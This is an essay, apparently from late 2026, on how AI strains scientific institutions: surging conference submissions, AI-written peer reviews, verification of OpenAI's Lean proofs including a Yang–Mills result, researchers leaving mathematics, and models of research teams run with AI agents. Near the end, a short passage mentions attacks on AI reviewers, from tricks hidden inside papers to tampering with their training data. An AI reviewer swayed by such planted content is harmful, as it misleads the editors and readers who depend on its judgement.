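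One reader of the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticises are about much more capable systems. This is a fair objection to the parts about faulty AI-written code, but it doesn't affect the point about attention, because people would still need time to read good papers.

### Three times the submissions

The queue for peer review is easiest to see in machine learning, where most new papers go to a few large conferences and volunteers review them. One of these conferences, ICLR, received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, according to official figures in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per paper and four per reviewer. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000. The same reviewers would each have to write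 about 13 reviews to give every paper four.

Submissions to other venues are growing in the same way. According to *Rejoinder* (2026), ICML, another large conference, received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) puts that at more than twice the 2025 number. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, received a record 42,152 in October 2026, even though it had recently limited how many each author may submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) describes that limit as an attempt to curb low-quality AI output. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions. It also asks each paper's authors to supply a reviewer, but about a fifth of the 2026 papers came without one.

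AI is probably not the only cause, because machine learning was growing quickly anyway. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns against concluding from the counts alone that automation caused the growth. The counts do show that a field can triple its output in a year while the number of qualified reviewers hardly changes.

Some reviewers have responded by handing the work to AI. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey that found that reviewers in that field have an unsustainable workload, cites an estimate that AI very likely wrote 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews. ICML put hidden marks in papers to detect AI use and found that about 1 percent of all reviews broke a ban the reviewers had explicitly accepted. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the conference then rejected 497 papers.

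Peer review was already unreliable. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large conference, tested the consistency of its decisions and found that acceptance depended considerably on who reviewed the paper. A heavier reviewing load will probably make reviews worse, which would make acceptance a less useful guide to which papers are worth reading.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Mathematicians can let a computer check a proof, but they still have to make sure that it proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows that even a two-line Lean statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Longer statements are much harder to read. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

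OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena had no reason to expect the other statements to be wrong, but five weeks after the release, nobody had checked them systematically.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, received much closer attention. The company gave it to five physicists, who compared its definitions with the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that OpenAI's theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work on which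 the construction rests, a fault that checking the proof by computer can't detect.

The committee withheld the material while it worked, which started a second dispute, as mathematicians pressed for its release. In early November the committee promised to release the Lean version soon, but the 1,147-page written proof had to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). On November 25 the committee released everything it still held. Douglas and colleagues still think a short check before publication is valuable, but they now say the physics community should set the policy, not the group that applies it.

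One result took five leading experts several weeks of work. Most AI results won't need that much care, but no field has enough experts to give that care to hundreds of results at once.

Arguments over credit can also slow science by making researchers more secretive. Some of the mathematicians whose rumoured progress prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes say the company treated them unfairly. OpenAI denies any ties to their research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage their subject.

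### Fewer people to understand the results

AI seems to help individual scientists more than it helps their fields. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) compared tens of millions of papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. The papers that used AI also covered a range of topics that was about 5 percent narrower. The threefold difference probably overstates the benefit, since productive scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. The 5 percent narrowing is modest. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the study also found that papers using AI solve known problems more often than they raise new ones. If that continues, more AI copies would mostly add work on problems that many people already study.

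Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will remove people's reasons for understanding a subject. They give the example of William Thurston, a mathematician who proved the most important theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) while he was still young. Other mathematicians then left the field, although plenty of interesting problems remained. His papers were hard to read, and newcomers saw little credit to be won. Thurston thought neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if people had stayed.

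The same thing may be starting across mathematics. In late October 2026, three doctoral students at MIT published a survey in which 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers described how AI was affecting their plans. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) give the main results.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
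|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a permanent university post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Respondents had volunteered, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and only 8 percent had definitely decided to change course. But almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its October papers. Some said they had stopped talking about unfinished work, because a colleague could give the problem to an AI model and solve it first. If many of these people leave, there will be fewer mathematicians to explain the growing number of theorems from AI companies.

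Universities could reward understanding directly. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggest that departments hire and examine people through talks, discussion and joint work instead of relying on their papers. They also want mathematicians to interpret and connect what AI finds, and to repair and formalise the existing literature. The day after the October release, however, the Association for Human Mathematics denied that the papers had advanced the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM 2026).

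Human understanding matters more to the pace of discovery in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics, understanding is largely the purpose of the work, but a better weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands how the model made it. If AI copies can build on one another's results, research can continue without human readers, though people would have less influence over its direction.

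### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

Funding and approvals add further delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to ethics and biosafety reviews, permission to use data, hiring, and peer review, each of which can take months. By Amdahl's law, if such waits take up two years of a three-year study, AI that did the rest instantly would shorten the study by only a third.

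Firms then have to use the result. Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek, writing for EIG, argue that millions of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom, because a shortage of good ideas isn't the main thing holding back growth. They rely on the study by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, which found that ideas had not become harder to find.

The problem seems to lie between firms, since the most productive ones are doing well while the rest fall further behind. The study doesn't support the conclusion some people draw, that firms are bad at putting their own ideas into practice. One reader replied that AI could help knowledge spread, since copies can pass on everything they know in seconds. A small firm can rent the same model as the market leader, but it may have to change how it works before the model is much use.

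Electricity is the best-known case of such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories benefited from it. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine but kept the shafts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings.

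Part of the delay in switching factories to electric motors was rational, because an old factory could still earn a profit and a new one was expensive. AI should spread faster than electric motors did, since it runs on computers that firms already have or can rent. AI copies can also help plan the reorganisation. But a university that uses AI to write more papers of the usual kind, for the usual journals, has reorganised little, like a factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor.

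### One leader and many agents

A research team is the smallest institution that has to reorganise. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), the economist Johan Fourie models a laboratory whose leader chooses the direction and judges the results while others carry out the work. The leader has a fixed amount of attention. AI makes the work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a growing share of the tasks. The number of people on the team therefore rises at first and later falls.

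The table uses Fourie's benchmark values, in which an AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs and 1 percent more work raises the laboratory's output by 0.6 percent. All figures are multiples of the level before AI.

| Share of tasks AI does | Work done | Output | Team members besides the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 80 percent | 24 times | 6.7 times | 4.8 times |
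| 90 percent | 64 times | 12 times | 6.4 times |
| 99 percent | 255 times | 28 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 percent | 316 times | 32 times | none |

If everything except the leader's judgement is automated, 316 times as much work gives 32 times the output. The gain is less than proportional because one person's attention has to cover all the work. The exponent of 0.6 used to calculate this gain is an assumption, and Fourie also tries values from 0.4 to 0.8. In this model, more work always helps, however thinly the leader's attention is spread, which seems optimistic for 316 times as much work.

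Fourie expects teams to start shrinking first in number theory, algebra and theoretical computer science, where almost none of the work is physical. His central estimate is early 2027 if only AI's abilities matter, and mid-2028 if adoption takes time. If the share of AI-capable tasks that researchers hand over has a ceiling somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, the chance that teams shrink at all is about half.

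The data don't yet settle whether AI changes the size of research teams. Fourie followed 2,279 research leaders through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025. We would expect this if hardly anyone was using AI agents yet. In a survey from early 2026, 20 percent of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and most of the increase in use came in the last days of 2025.

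The model treats the leader's judgement as given, but people usually acquire it by doing the work that AI would take over. Fourie notes that automation could therefore reduce the supply of future leaders. For a while, this would make people who can direct thousands of copies even scarcer.

### Institutions staffed by AI

All these bottlenecks depend on people continuing to do the reviewing, explaining and managing. AI copies could do that work too, and the number of reviewers would then grow as fast as the number of authors.

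Computing power would hardly limit reviewing by AI copies. Suppose each of ICLR's 60,000 papers got four reviews, and each review took the equivalent of a researcher's full working day. Chan and colleagues use a figure of 500,000 tokens for such a day, so the reviews would need 120 billion tokens. OpenAI's agents used slightly more than that on Navier–Stokes alone, and by Chan and colleagues' estimate the company's chips could produce that many in about 15 minutes. Other copies could write summaries suited to each reader's level, search for connections between fields, repeat the calculations in every new paper and decide which experiments to pay for.

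A new company could adopt AI copies even if existing institutions didn't agree to. It could put a few people in charge and copies in every other job, and it would have no old habits to change. If it developed better products sooner, its rivals would have to follow or lose their customers, and a country that let such companies operate would put pressure on countries that didn't. Electrification supports this view, because young industries that were building new factories anyway adopted electric power first.

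At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes this as the first trial of its kind at a major conference. The reviews were clearly labelled and only gave extra information to the people who made the decisions. *When AI reviews science* (2026) mentions a more radical experiment, a 2025 conference where AI systems were both the main authors and the referees. In mathematics, OpenAI published its October results without waiting for a journal. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, using a library of definitions that AI had written. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the library's key definitions, and considers Axiom's working proof the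 best evidence that they are right.

If copies of one model write a paper and other copies review it, the reviewers are likely to miss the same errors that the writers missed. Human reviewers share this weakness to a lesser degree. Authors can also learn what an AI reviewer tends to approve. *When AI reviews science* describes attacks on AI reviewers, from tricks inside a paper to tampering with the reviewer's training data. These risks are smallest where a result can be checked without relying on a reader's opinion, as when a program has to run or Lean has to accept a proof.

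Competition will probably replace slow institutions much sooner in fields where bad results are quickly noticed. A customer soon notices if a chip is slow or a program crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few people in science have an incentive to correct a flawed result, so errors can last for years. They found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A laboratory run by AI copies could publish quickly and win grants long before anyone noticed that its results were wrong. Competition between American firms also seems weaker than it used to be. Research cited by Goldschlag and Ozimek found fewer fast-growing firms, and market leaders that had more political connections but innovated less.

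Law and custom still reserve some decisions for people. Regulators decide whether a drug may go on sale, and committees decide whether an experiment on human subjects is ethical. American and British courts have ruled that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. The two main professional societies in computing, ACM and IEEE, have policies on the use of AI in peer review, partly because giving an unpublished paper to an AI tool can breach confidentiality, as *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) explains. Even at Google, which doesn't need outside permission to use AI on its own code, staff still steer or contribute to most code changes.

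Some of these restrictions could disappear quickly. In 2026 one leading conference on computer architecture, ISCA, banned AI from reviewing, while another, ASPLOS, allowed it if reviewers disclosed it. Only 56 percent of ICLR's reviewers in 2025 opposed official AI reviews, and reviewers who each face 13 papers may change their minds. Drug regulators have more reason to move slowly, because a wrong approval can harm patients and they would learn little about that risk from a better AI record in peer review.
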